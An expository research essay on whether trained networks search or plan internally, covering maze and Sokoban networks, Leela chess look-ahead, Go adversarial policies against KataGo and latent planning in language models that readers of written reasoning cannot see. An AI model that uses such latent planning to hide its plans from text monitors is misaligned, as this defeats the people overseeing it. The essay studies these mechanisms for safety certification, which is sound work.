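Other maze studies have found components that a search would need, but not a search itself. In *Structured World Representations in Maze-Solving Transformers*, Ivanitskiy, Spies and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers on mazes written as text. The input lists every pair of connected squares in random order, followed by the start and the target. The network writes the route one square at a time.

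On new 6 × 6 mazes without loops, the larger of the two main networks wrote exactly the right route 82.4% of the time. Its route reached the target 99.2% of the time, sometimes by going through a wall. The first real choice of direction was the hardest step, with 86.7% accuracy, compared with 98.0% for a step picked at random from the route.

Probes could reconstruct most of the walls from the activations at a single token, the one just before the route begins, so the network had a map before it produced the first step. In the smaller network, the researchers also found attention heads that concentrate on squares one open step from the current one, which they call adjacency heads. A later paper, *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks* (2024), found that such networks use their internal maps.

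A map and a list of neighbouring squares would be as useful to heuristics as to a search. The difficulty of the first choice is also consistent with both, because that choice depends on the most distant consequences, while following a corridor afterwards is easy. Ivanitskiy and colleagues did not show that the network represents several candidate routes or compares them, and their evidence about the attention heads was only correlational. An inspector could not conclude from this evidence whether the network searches.

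In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied a network with 15 convolutional layers, which process a picture through small local kernels. The network learned by reinforcement learning to reach a piece of cheese in a maze. In training, the cheese was always near the top right corner. When the researchers placed it elsewhere, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner, an example of a misdirected goal.

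About halfway through the network, 11 of 128 channels track the position of the cheese. The researchers replaced these channels' activations with activations from another maze. At the point where the paths to the two goals split, this changed the most likely move in 40% of cases if the cheese was somewhere else in the other maze, but in only 11% if it was in the same place. Raising just one of the layer's 32,768 activations often sent the network to a different part of the maze, though the researchers could not send it everywhere.

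Researchers could move the maze network's goal but did not find out how the network gets there, whereas in DRC(3,3), the Sokoban network, they could watch routes grow but found no goal that they could swap for another. The maze network's behaviour suggests that it relies on heuristics, at least when choosing between its two goals. Distances predicted whether it would go for the cheese with 82.4% accuracy, compared with 71.4% for always guessing "cheese", and the straight-line distance still mattered after the researchers accounted for the number of steps. If the network chose by comparing routes, its choice should depend on the number of steps and not on the straight-line distance through walls. It could still use some kind of search to follow a route once it has chosen a goal.

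A network whose route appears all at once may still be searching. *TACIT* (2026) describes a network that gradually turns a picture of a maze into a picture of its solution. In all 20 mazes examined, the beginning, middle and end of the route appeared at the same moment. *TACIT* contrasts this sharply with algorithms such as breadth-first search, which explore outwards step by step. But breadth-first search has no route to show until it reaches the goal and follows its recorded steps back to the start, so an observer who saw only its answer would also see the whole route appear at once.

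Language models can instead write out the exploration as text. *From Pixels to BFS* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 solved 96% of a set of maze pictures, and that the leading models solved mazes by listing possible paths. They gave up when a path was too long to list within the token limit.

### Two inspectors

Suppose two inspectors receive DRC(3,3) together with everything researchers have found out about it. The first counts a process as search only if it evaluates the predicted outcome of each plan and selects the plan with the highest value. This follows the definition in the 2024 paper, which allows the plans to be partial. She finds routes that grow, fade and suppress each other, but nothing that represents a plan's value, so she certifies that the network does not search.

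The second inspector accepts any internal quantity that rises near the objective and determines which candidate is chosen. He points to the two routes in the path channels, their strengths and the winner-takes-all kernels, and refuses to sign the certificate. Neither inspector is wrong about the network. They agree about every activation and would predict the same result for the experiment with the 13-square route.

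Something close to this has already happened within one research group. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues reported, with "low confidence", that the network they studied lacked explicit search. They had failed to train a probe for the value of a plan, and they had found neither simultaneous plans nor a mechanism for choosing between them. A year later they had found competing routes and a selection mechanism in the same network, which explains much of why they changed their minds. But they still hadn't found a value that tracks the reward of a whole plan, so the first inspector could sign her certificate today.

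The inspectors might also disagree about whether a search can span several moves. DRC(3,3) has only nine layers of computation between moves, and on a large board its routes take several moves to connect. An inspector who examined each move separately might see a few arrows grow by a few squares and find no complete search, while one who followed the activations across moves would see routes meet, fail and be replaced by others.

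The 2024 probe could already decode at least 90% of the network's box moves from its activations 50 steps before the network made them, so a developer would be wrong to read the first certificate as a limit on how far ahead the network plans.

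## Whether look-ahead inside a chess network decides its moves

The plan that researchers read from the Sokoban network's activations was usually the plan the network carried out, so knowing the mechanism helped predict the behaviour. Researchers have also found look-ahead in a chess network from the Leela project, but in thousands of positions the look-ahead supports a winning move that the network does not choose.

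### One token per square

The Leela policy network in most of these experiments is a transformer with 15 layers, each with 24 attention heads. Like Chessformer, it treats each of the 64 squares as a token, which according to Monroe and colleagues lets each token specialize in its own square instead of representing the whole board. At every layer, each square has its own list of numbers, called activations, and an attention head can carry information from one square to any other. To score a move, the network combines the final activations at the square where the piece starts with those at the square where it lands. Information about a move therefore tends to be stored at the squares involved in it, so researchers have a good idea of where to look.

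The network learned to predict how tree searches by an earlier Leela model had divided their visits among the moves. In such a search, each visit starts at the current position and follows, at every step, the move with the highest value of

Q(s, a) + c · P(s, a) · √(total visits from s) / (1 + N(s, a)).

Here Q is the average evaluation of the positions reached through move a, from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. N is the number of visits to the move, P is the probability that the policy network gives it, and c sets how much P counts.

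Suppose c is 2 and there are two legal moves, a quiet move to which the policy network gives 90% and a sacrifice to which it gives 10%. After 80 visits to the quiet move and 20 to the sacrifice, their average evaluations are 0 and 0.5. The formula gives about 0.22 for the quiet move and 0.60 for the sacrifice, so the search visits the sacrifice next. The search can therefore favour a different move from the policy network, and training then moves the policy network towards the search's result. The experiments below switch the search off and examine a single forward pass, which is enough for strong play.

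### Three signs of look-ahead

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) give an example in which White sacrifices a knight on g6. Black has to take it with a pawn, and White then checkmates by moving a rook to h4. They count each player's turn as one move, so the rook move is the third.

Their first evidence comes from activation patching. They altered each position slightly, by adding or removing a pawn or moving a piece, so that Leela no longer favoured the original move but a much weaker network's output hardly changed. Such a change should matter mainly to a player who looks ahead. They then inserted activations from the altered position into the run on the original, one square and one layer at a time. In early layers, patching the altered square had the largest effect, and in late layers it was g6, where the knight lands.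 In the middle layers, it was h4, which the rook reaches only on the third move.

The researchers measured these effects in log odds, log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability of the right move. Patching the third move's target square in layer 10 lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, which would take a probability of 50% to 13%. Apart from the altered square and the first move's target, patching the most influential other square in each puzzle lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average, which would take 50% to 37%.

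The second line of evidence concerns attention heads, one of which, L12H12, often carries information from the third move's target square to the first move's. A head has 64 × 64 = 4,096 attention weights, one for each pair of squares. Setting the weight between these two squares to zero lowered the log odds of the right move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. Setting the other 4,095 weights to zero all at once had a much smaller effect.

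Other heads connect squares that are a knight, bishop or rook move apart. If the third move brings a rook to a new square, the rook heads could help compute what the rook does from there. To test this, the researchers blocked information from leaving that square through the heads for the piece that moved there. In puzzles with lines longer than three moves, this lowered the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of cases, while blocking the heads for other pieces had little effect.

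A simple probe identified the third move with 92% accuracy on Leela, while the same kind of probe reached only 15% on a network with random parameters. The patching and attention experiments suggest that Leela also uses this information.

These results come from a narrow selection of positions. Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 puzzles from Lichess and kept about 22,500 in which Leela found the solution, the weaker network did not, and the opponent's reply was easy to predict. In 83% of these, the opponent replies on the square the player has just moved to, often to accept a sacrifice, compared with 47% in the original collection. The effects were generally weaker in the remaining 17%, so we can't infer how often the network looks ahead in ordinary games.

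Keeping only solved puzzles was sensible because the researchers needed to know which line to look for, but it meant that the look-ahead and the chosen move always agreed in their data. Their experiments could therefore show that look-ahead contributes to good moves, but not what happens when something else in the network favours a different move.

### Longer lines and rival moves

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the experiments to the fifth and seventh moves. Patching the fifth move's target square had a clear effect in many kinds of puzzle. The effect for the seventh move was small, and a probe for that move did only slightly better than one on a random network. These counts include both players' moves, so the seventh move is only the player's own fourth.

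The mechanism depends heavily on the type of position. L12H12 matters most when the opponent captures the piece that has just moved and the player then moves to a different square, especially if checkmate follows. Another head, L12H17, matters more in longer lines without a checkmate. When the first three moves all go to different squares, no single head stands out. But L12H12 often responds to the same pattern of squares whether it occurs in moves one to three or three to five. This suggests the network has learned something more general than a separate rule for each step, though Cruz could not determine whether it is planning or sophisticated pattern matching.

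Cruz also looked for puzzles in which the network gave each of two first moves a probability of at least 30% and the continuation after each was predictable. Only 609 of about four million puzzles met these and the other conditions. Patching the third move's square in one line often made the network more likely to choose the first move of the other line. The network therefore represents later moves from both lines. This doesn't show that it compares them, because the move probabilities add up to one, so lowering one raises the others.

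*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* examines in more detail how a newer Leela network handles rival moves. The researchers approximated each layer with a large set of simpler features, such as one that marks squares covered by an enemy rook. For the two moves the network rated most probable in a position, they found the 100 features that most affected each move's probability. On average, the two sets had about 13 features in common, or 7% of their combined features. When one move was clearly more probable, removing a feature changed later features for the same move by an average of 67%, but those for the rival move by less than 2%. The network seems to process its candidate moves largely in parallel.

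In one position from that study, White can checkmate immediately by taking the pawn on h7 with the queen. The network gave this move a probability of 28.8% and another move, a pawn capture, 35.8%. When the researchers removed White's own pawn on g2, which plays no part in the checkmate, the probability of the winning move rose to 91.7%. Disabling the feature that marks this pawn had almost the same effect. The researchers traced the network's original choice to defensive features, which had too much influence even though the network had the information it needed for the checkmate.

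### Solutions that the last layers discard

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *Iterative Inference in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, found similar failures on a much larger scale. They applied a version of the logit lens to the Leela network that Jenner and colleagues had studied, to see which move each layer would choose if later layers added nothing. Play improves with depth, from a rating of about 1000 in the middle layers to 1670 at the second-to-last layer and 2268 for the full network. In some puzzles, however, which they call forgotten puzzles, an earlier layer ranks the right move first but a later layer ranks another move above it.

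In a later revision of the paper, Sandmann and colleagues collected 8,648 forgotten puzzles with filters like those of Jenner and colleagues. The same filters yielded 23,601 puzzles that the network solved, so forgetting is not rare in such positions. They also required the network to give each of the player's later moves a probability above 50% once the game had reached that move, so the network could finish the winning line but failed to start it. About 87% of the puzzles involve a sacrifice, and in 68% of them the network chose a quiet move instead.

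The look-ahead mechanism still operates in these positions. In 85.9% of the 5,597 puzzles that suited the test, patching the third move's square had an effect larger than 95% of those from random squares. A probe identified the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles. In one example, the right move had a final probability of 5.8%, and setting the single L12H12 weight to zero lowered it to 1.0%. Look-ahead was raising the right move's probability, but other parts of the network outweighed it.

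An earlier layer could also favour the right move for a crude reason, such as a general preference for captures and checks. To test this, the researchers took 2,068 puzzles in which look-ahead was present and the second-to-last layer already ranked the right move first. When they set the L12H12 weight to zero, the move lost first place in 29.9% of these puzzles, compared with 9.8% when they zeroed the head's other 4,095 weights. When they also zeroed the corresponding weight in another head, the figure rose to 44.4%. These are minimum estimates, because the information can take other routes. The experiment shows that the earlier layer's answer depended on look-ahead in several hundred of the 8,648 positions.

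### A preference for safe moves

Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the last layers were too cautious. The old chess engine Stockfish 8 contains hand-written measures of things like king safety and threats. For each layer, the researchers calculated how much its preferred moves would change such a measure on average:

Δc = Σ π(m) · [c(after m) − c(before m)],

where c is the measure, π(m) is the layer's probability for move m, and the sum runs over all legal moves. Earlier layers put more weight on attacking the opponent's king and making threats. Late layers shifted towards protecting their own king and reducing the opponent's threats.

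The researchers then looked for the direction in the activations that makes the network give more weight to reducing the opponent's threats, and pushed the activations in the opposite direction just before the final layer. They chose the strength of the push using a general set of 10,000 puzzles. When they applied the same push to forgotten puzzles outside that set, the network solved 71.7% of them. On the general set, it solved 519 more puzzles than before and lost 129 that it had previously solved. Pushing in random directions helped much less.

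This is good evidence that a preference for safe moves contributes to the failures, but it may not fully explain them. Every puzzle has a winning move, often a sacrifice, so encouraging bolder play should raise the score even if it would lose ordinary games. Steering also does more than restore discarded answers, since it solved 34.4% of the general puzzles in which the right move had never been on top at any layer. The researchers checked whether steering simply favoured captures, checks and sacrifices, and found that this explained only part of its effect. They have not identified the circuit that produces the preference for safe moves.

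The training target does not seem to be at fault. When the researchers ran the training search on the forgotten puzzles, it spent an average of 93.1% of its visits on the right move. If these positions had come up in training, the network would have learned to prefer the solution. Sandmann and colleagues think that the positions probably never came up, and that the network favored cautious play, which works well in most games. The final layer is useful in other puzzles. The second-to-last layer ranks the right move first in only 76.7% of the puzzles that the full network solves.

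### Predicting behaviour from a mechanism

On a forgotten puzzle, repeating Jenner's experiments would reveal look-ahead along the winning line, even though the network does not play it. Predicting the move would also require knowing what else affects the output and how strongly. This matters for the argument about mesa-optimizers, which depends on the assumption that an internal search chooses the system's actions. A network could contain a real planner, and so fail a certificate of no search, while heuristics still decided much of what it did.

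A quiet move also doesn't show that the network failed to look ahead. A small change to its activations often makes it play the correct sacrifice instead, and so does a little external search. The full engine found the first move in 53.7% of the forgotten puzzles when limited to eight positions per search, and in 92.0% when limited to 128. Tests that look only at a network's behavior could therefore underestimate its abilities.

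Sandmann and colleagues found forgotten puzzles in several other Leela networks, but they tested the causes in only one. Chess puzzles also favour conflict between look-ahead and caution, since the winning move often looks dangerous at first. We don't know how often the two disagree in ordinary positions, or whether the same thing happens to plans in other kinds of network.

### Whether following one line is a search

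Jenner and colleagues distinguish look-ahead along a single line from search, which compares several lines, and say they did not test for search. The distinction is reasonable, since a chess player who recognizes a familiar knight sacrifice may know the next two moves from memory without considering any alternative. In a post also titled *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner called the evidence of look-ahead clear but the results "only mildly useful for AI safety".

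In the later experiments, Leela's network looks more like a search, because it develops several candidate moves and gives each a score. The candidates hardly affect each other, but a search can evaluate moves separately, as the program around Ruoss and colleagues' chess network does with each legal move. For Leela's computation to count as a search, however, its scores would have to reflect how good the predicted outcomes are.

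The forgotten puzzles suggest that look-ahead often doesn't decide the network's move. Leela has a second output that estimates the chances of a win, a draw and a loss. In 97.0% of the forgotten puzzles, this output rates the position after the right move above the position after the move the network chose. A one-move search that compared the two positions using this output would therefore nearly always pick the right move, but a single pass of the network doesn't. The single pass looks more like a sum of influences, one of which is look-ahead. This counts against a complete search that controls the output, but it doesn't rule out a partial search that other influences outweigh.

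A full chess search also has to consider several replies by the opponent and assume the opponent will choose the strongest. The experiments can't show whether Leela does this, because the filters kept only puzzles with one obvious reply. Patching the squares of the opponent's moves had little effect when those squares were different from the squares of the player's moves, although Cruz's probes could often decode the opponent's moves from the activations. A better test would use positions in which the opponent has two plausible replies and only one of them refutes the player's move. If the network compares replies, suppressing its representation of the refutation should make it more likely to play the move, while suppressing its representation of the harmless reply should make little difference.

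## How far planning without search reaches beyond the training data

Chess networks plan well in positions like those they trained on. A certificate that a network does not search might still be reassuring if such networks lose their skill whenever they meet something new, because they would then be competent only in situations that developers had anticipated. Theory and experiments give this hope some support, but not enough to rely on it.

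### What complexity theory rules out

Computer scientists classify problems by how the work grows with the problem's size, n. A problem is in P if a program can solve it in a number of steps that grows no faster than some power of n, such as n³. For a problem in NP, a program can check a proposed solution that quickly, but finding one may take far longer. Most experts expect P and NP to differ.

*Learning How to Search for Plans with Exponentially Less Space* (Drexler, Fritzsche and colleagues, 2026) uses this distinction to show what a policy can't do without search. Suppose a policy chooses each move in polynomial time and reaches the goal of every solvable task in a polynomial number of moves, without backtracking. Running it would also show whether a task has a solution, because it would reach the goal within the move limit if and only if one exists. For some classes of planning problems,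 deciding whether a solution exists is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in NP, so no such policy can solve every solvable task in those classes unless P = NP. Sokoban is one of these classes because it is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems that can be solved with polynomial memory and unlimited time.

This limit barely constrains how well a network can do on the levels it is likely to be given. It allows a policy to solve every level with up to 50 boxes, or 99.9% of the levels of each size. A search that must stop after, say, n³ steps can't solve every level either. Search's advantage on the hardest levels comes from running for exponential time, when it is allowed to.

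Many planning problems aren't hard in this sense. Drexler and colleagues had a language model write policies for 43 collections of planning tasks, such as stacking blocks and delivering packages. The model could mark decisions where a policy might have to try several options and backtrack, but it marked none in 32 of the 43 policies. Overall, the policies solved 1,709 of 1,890 test tasks, more than any of the three planners used for comparison. Both Sokoban policies needed marked decisions, with up to seven real choices per level in one benchmark and up to 35 in the other.

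In *Learning to Search and Searching to Learn for Generalization in Planning*, Aichmüller, Hesse and Geffner (2026) tested the same network with and without search. The network learned from searches to rate each available action by how few steps would remain after it. A program can take the highest-rated action every time, or use the ratings to guide a search that returns to earlier options when they look more promising.

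| Tasks | Highest-rated action | With search |
|---|---|---|
| Sokoban, 10 × 10 boards | 68% | 100% |
| Sokoban, boards up to 99 × 99 | 14% | 32% |
| Blocksworld (restacking blocks) | 100% | 79% |
| Spanner (collecting tools to tighten nuts) | 100% | 27% |

In Blocksworld, the network trained on tasks with at most 29 blocks but solved every test task without search, including one with 488 blocks. Search made the results worse, partly because large tasks have so many possible actions that the search used up its budget. The ratings also became unreliable for comparing distant situations, although they still ranked the actions within one situation well. Mistakes matter more in Sokoban, because a policy that can't undo a bad push has to get every push right.

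### Long computations in a few layers

One might expect a network with 16 layers to follow the consequences of at most 16 moves. Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, showed that this is wrong. They studied systems with a finite number of states, in which each input changes the state according to a fixed rule:

q_t = δ(q_{t−1}, σ_t)

Here q_t is the state after t inputs, σ_t is the latest input and δ is the rule. For example, a walker in a corridor of four cells receives a list of left and right moves, and stays put when a move would hit an end wall. The obvious way to find the walker's final position is to follow the moves one at a time.

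A network can instead work out where a block of moves takes a walker from each starting cell. "Right, right" takes a walker from cells 1, 2, 3 and 4 to cells 3, 4, 4 and 4, and "left, left" takes it to cells 1, 1, 1 and 2. Combining the two blocks shows that "right, right, left, left" takes it to cells 1, 2, 2 and 2. If the network combines neighbouring moves into pairs, then pairs into fours, and so on, it needs seven rounds for 100 moves.

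Liu and colleagues call this a shortcut. They proved that a transformer can simulate any system of this kind with a depth that grows only with the logarithm of the number of inputs. For many systems, a fixed depth is enough for any number of inputs, and the corridor needs just two layers. Tracking five cups while somebody shuffles them is an exception, because no fixed depth is enough unless the complexity classes TC⁰ and NC¹, which experts believe to be different, are the same.

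Training can find such shortcuts. Liu and colleagues trained transformers with 1 to 16 layers on 19 systems, using sequences of 100 inputs. For every system, the best of 20 training runs reached more than 99% accuracy on new sequences. Training used at most a million of the at least 2¹⁰⁰ possible sequences, so the networks can't have memorized the answers.

However, the shortcuts were less accurate on inputs unlike the training data. In one task, the network had to determine whether a sequence of zeros and ones contained an odd or even number of ones. Ones made up about half of each training sequence, and accuracy fell when they were much rarer or more common. The network probably counted all the ones and then looked up whether the total was odd or even, so it failed on totals it had rarely seen. A step-by-step method doesn't need the total, because it only switches between "odd" and "even"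 each time it reads a one. Accuracy also fell sharply on sequences longer than those in training. Recurrent networks, which process one input at a time, made no mistakes in either test. Transformers did equally well when trained to write out each intermediate state and favour recent text.

A network with a shortcut for predicting where a list of moves leads isn't necessarily a planner, because a planner must choose moves as well as predict their consequences. But a planner with few layers may still predict many moves ahead. The counting example also shows why it is hard to tell from outside what will be new to a network. A sequence with 80 ones looks ordinary, but it requires a total that the network never learned to handle. Similarly, the maze network DT-Net failed when the start was no longer a dead end.

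### Chess with three queens

Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, tested how well a chess policy handles positions unlike its training data. They trained a transformer with 270 million parameters to name Stockfish's preferred move in about 525 million positions. They excluded every position that can arise only after a pawn has turned into another piece, such as one with three white queens. They then tested the network on positions of that kind and on stranger ones, without restricting it to legal moves.

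| Positions | Legal moves | Agreed with Stockfish's top move |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary positions | 100% | 56.3% |
| Ordinary puzzles | 100% | 70.5% |
| Puzzles of the removed kind | 99.6% | 67.7% |
| Other positions with extra pieces | 97.2% | 30.5% |
| Starting positions from Chess960 | 96.5% | 22.7% |
| Up to 15 knights and four rooks against a king | 90.2% | 2.0% |

The network clearly learned how the pieces move, not just which moves are common in familiar positions. Its choice of moves generalized less well, though the last column sometimes exaggerates the decline. In Chess960, which shuffles the pieces on the back row, many opening moves are about equally good, and the network's move was among Stockfish's top ten in 88.8% of positions. With the knights and rooks, that figure was only 13.8%, so the network made poor use of its enormous advantage.

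Whole games are a better test of strategy. In ordinary chess, the network finished a tournament 115 rating points above Stockfish at skill level 2, a deliberately weakened setting, but it finished 124 points below it in Chess960, where the pieces start in shuffled positions. Against people and bots on Lichess, its ratings for the two games were almost equal (1550 and 1571). Mészáros and colleagues suggest that people also rely on remembered openings and patterns, so shuffling the pieces hurts them as well as the network, whereas Stockfish searches the same way wherever the pieces start.

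In Horde, White has 36 pawns and no king, and Black wins by capturing every pawn. The network came last in this tournament but won 76 of its 250 games as Black without being given the new goal. A search program can adapt to a new goal only if it is given that goal. Ordinary Stockfish can't play Horde because its goal is checkmate, so the researchers used a version built for chess variants.

### Language models on random boards

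General language models did much worse on unfamiliar chess positions. In *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026) tested several models on three kinds of position, with 500 of each. The familiar positions had each occurred at least 1,000 times in a database of games between strong players. The researchers created less familiar ones by playing ten random moves for each side, and very unfamiliar ones by scattering both kings and up to ten other pieces per side across the board.

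Gemini 3 Flash, set to write as little reasoning as its settings allowed, chose an illegal move in 0.2% of familiar positions, 8.2% of positions reached by random moves and 51.6% of scattered positions. Claude Opus 4.6 had error rates of 2.2%, 17.0% and 72.0%, though some of its errors were answers in the wrong format. The chess engine Leela made no illegal moves. The rules are the same in every position, so the illegal moves are good evidence that the two language models don't apply the rules reliably.

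The decline in move quality is harder to interpret. Pleiss and colleagues measured it in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn, and counted an illegal move as a loss of 1,000. They acknowledge that the scattered positions may be harder as well as less familiar. A moderate amount of written reasoning reduced GPT-5's average loss from about 50 to 12 in familiar positions and from about 850 to 299 in scattered ones. The proportional improvement was smaller in the scattered positions, so they suggest that reasoning mainly amplifies what a model has memorized. This conclusion seems too strong, because the absolute improvement was far larger in those positions.

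The specialized chess network rarely made illegal moves, even with 15 knights on the board and without written reasoning. The two experiments used different positions, so we can't compare their numbers directly. But poor performance in one search-free model doesn't show what another could learn from more suitable data.

### A solver that hardly uses its search

A system can also contain a search that contributes very little. *Anatomy of a Sound Neural Reasoner* (Komissarov, 2026) studies a program that solves small Sudoku puzzles. The program keeps a list of the digits still possible in each cell, and a neural network crosses digits off. If several digits remain, the program picks one and continues. If it reaches a contradiction, it starts again. It gives an answer only after an exact check confirms that the grid obeys the rules.

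Komissarov expected a better search to solve more puzzles, so he added backtracking, a record of failed grids and a learned method for choosing the next cell. He tested the program on 180 puzzles of 6 × 6 cells with only 14 clues each, compared with 20 in training. The additions reduced wasted work, cutting the number of wrong grids from 74,864 to 50, but the improved search solved the same 137 puzzles as the simple one.

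The network's first pass usually determined the outcome. In all 43 failures, it eliminated a digit that the solution needed, and the program could not restore it. It made no such mistake in the 137 solved puzzles. The program's code contained a search, but on these puzzles the program was in effect an amortized solver with a checker attached.

The mistakes depended on which digits appeared where. Renaming the digits, so that every 1 becomes a 4 and so on, doesn't make a Sudoku harder. Komissarov ran each pass on eight renamed versions of the puzzle and kept every digit that survived in at least one of them. The program then solved all 180 puzzles without further training. On 9 × 9 puzzles, renaming digits during training raised the success rate from less than 1% to 96.5%.

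Search did help with a different problem, in which the program had to colour 40 connected points with three colours so that no two neighbours matched, starting with none coloured. Any solution stays valid if you swap two colours, so every point can have any colour in some solution, and the network can't correctly cross anything off until the program has made a choice. On the easiest of these problems, the first pass settled only 1.4% of the points, and backtracking raised the success rate by an average of 2.9 percentage points over three training runs. As connections were added between the points, the program soon failed on every problem, although an ordinary backtracking program needed about a millisecond for each.

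### How Go programs lose to weak play

Systems that search can also fail in new situations. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, combines a neural network with Monte Carlo tree search. In Go, players capture groups of stones by surrounding them. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes an opponent that gets KataGo to form a ring of stones and then surrounds the ring. KataGo evaluates the ring as safe until it is too late to save it. The opponent otherwise plays badly, and amateurs can easily learn to defend against the trick.

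*Adversarial policies in Go*, the researchers' website, reports that the opponent beat KataGo in 97.3% of games when KataGo made 4,096 visits per move, far more than KataGo needs to outplay any human. The opponent could win even when KataGo made ten million visits per move, and one of the researchers learned to beat several top programs in the same way without a computer's help.

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences. The first, which KataGo's developer had already adopted, was to add ring positions to its training. This stopped the original attack, but a new opponent beat the December 2023 version in 65% of games at 4,096 visits and, according to *Beyond the Board*, in 27% at 65,536 visits. Another opponent won 56% of games against the May 2024 version at 65,536 visits. The other two defences, nine rounds of training against successively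 newer attackers and replacing KataGo's type of network with a transformer, didn't solve the problem either.

More search helps, but it still relies on the network to suggest moves and judge positions, so the network's blind spots limit it. A commenter on the forum version of *Beyond the Board* suggested that the network might rate the crucial moves so low that the search would need an enormous number of visits to reveal the danger.

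Recent games show how this weakness differs from ordinary defeat. In July 2026, the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, beat KataGo two games to one (강, *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승*, 2026). He played conventionally, but with a two-stone head start, worth about 17 points according to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026). A month later, the former world champion Ke Jie said that people could beat the best programs by playing chaotic, apparently stupid moves, even when the program gets a nine-stone head start (凤凰网, *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式*, 2026).

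### A test for searchers and imitators

A policy that ran without search handled towers with 17 times as many blocks as any in training, while a Go program that searches failed against a ring of stones. Performance on unfamiliar problems therefore doesn't reliably show whether a system searches. Performance on problems where the system has to try options that turn out to be wrong, such as Sokoban and the colouring problem, is a better sign. A system that only imitates search can avoid those options only if it has learned to recognize something about them in advance.

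A useful test would vary the need for such trial and error separately from familiarity. For example, researchers could draw Sokoban levels from one generator and sort them by how many dead ends an ordinary planner explores. If a system searches, extra computing time should help it most on levels with many dead ends. The choice of planner matters, since A*'s effort on a level didn't predict how much thinking time DRC(3,3) needed.

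Applying a symmetry to a puzzle can change how familiar it is to a network without changing how difficult it is. Renaming the digits in a Sudoku gives the network a different input but leaves every dead end in place, so a solver that works from the rules should do equally well on both versions. Komissarov's first network would have failed this test. A network of the same design trained on renamed digits would do much better, even though it still filled in about 95% of the blank cells in one pass. Doing well on the test therefore doesn't show that a network searches, and a network that does badly might improve with more training.

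## How much planning a language model can do in one forward pass

A language model can plan in writing, where people can read the plan, or latently, in its activations. Latent planning worries people who monitor AI systems by reading their text, because the plan may never appear there. Researchers have looked for latent planning in models writing verse, and have measured how much of it models can do by giving them puzzles they must answer without writing out any steps.

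### Choosing the rhyme first

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic had Claude 3.5 Haiku complete a couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". It wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers expected to find that the model had improvised until the last word and then picked one that rhymed.

Claude's activations can be broken down into features, some of which respond to a particular word. At the line break after "grab it", before Claude began the second line, features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active.

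To test whether the model used those features, the researchers changed them and let it continue. When they suppressed the "rabbit" features, Claude ended the line with "habit" instead and changed the words leading up to it. They also injected features for "rabbit" or "green" into 25 other poems, and the line ended with the injected word in 70% of cases. After a first line about moonlight, for example, injecting "green" replaced a line about a peaceful night with one about a meadow. In the carrot poem, such changes affected the last word only when they were made at the line break.

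The model therefore used the planned word both to end the line and to choose the words leading up to it. This is look-ahead but weak evidence of search. "Rabbit" and "habit" were active together as candidates, but the experiment doesn't show that Claude compared the lines they would lead to. The researchers also found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Their method may have missed some, or Claude may sometimes improvise.

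When a language model writes a rhyming poem, the forward pass that processes a line break can pick the rhyme word for the next line, but writing that line takes another pass for each token. Those later passes can read the activations stored at the line break, so a plan can last for the whole line without appearing in the text.

### From "an" to "accountant"

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, looked for the same ability in Qwen-3, a family of open models. They first defined planning more strictly, because being able to predict a model's later output doesn't show that the model plans. If a model always writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, a probe could predict many of its future tokens, but the model needs no plan to produce them.

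One definition of planning in language models has two conditions. An internal representation of a future word must cause the model to write that word later (forward planning), and it must also cause the model to write earlier words that prepare for that word (backward planning). In "The capital of Texas is Austin", a model may represent "Austin" as soon as it reads "Texas", and this may be why it writes "Austin" two words later. But it plans backward only if that representation also causes it to write "is", which is unlikely because "is" would fit any capital.

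The simplest test of backward planning uses "a" and "an". A model that reads "Someone who handles financial records is" should write "an", but only because "accountant" comes next. Hanna and Ameisen tested five models with between 0.6 and 14 billion parameters. All five were good at writing "a" where it was correct. The two smallest wrote "a" every time, the middle two sometimes wrote "an" where it was correct, and only the 14-billion-parameter model got more than 80% of the "an" cases right. In a similar test, the smaller models could work out that one dog was left but still wrote "there are 1 dog", so their trouble wasn't always in finding the later word.

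Setting the features for the planned word "accountant" to zero made the article "an" less likely, and multiplying them by five in cases where a model had failed made "an" much more likely. This also worked in the four- and eight-billion-parameter models, which seem to have the mechanism but often fail to activate it. Neither change had much effect where "a" was correct, probably because the models write "a" by default.

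Hanna and Ameisen found similar planning for "an accountant" and "is 1". The model might treat "an accountant" as a single long word and plan nothing, but they argue that this is much less plausible for "is 1". Even so, the test only requires a model to plan one word past the next.

Rhyming couplets require a longer plan, and Qwen-3 did worse on them than Claude. The 14-billion-parameter model found a proper rhyme about 60% of the time, but it wrote most of the second line without preparing for one. Some of its features then detected that the line was about to end and made the model attend back to the end of the first line to retrieve the sound it had to match.

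To test for planning, the researchers suppressed the features for the rhyme sound at the end of the first line and strengthened those for another sound. The larger models then switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time, which is forward planning. The researchers next removed the last word from both the new line and the original one, and had the altered model complete them. It ended both lines with the new rhyme about equally often, so it hadn't written the new line to suit that rhyme. They saw hints of such backward planning only for short phrases, such as "in the night", and only in a small minority of couplets.

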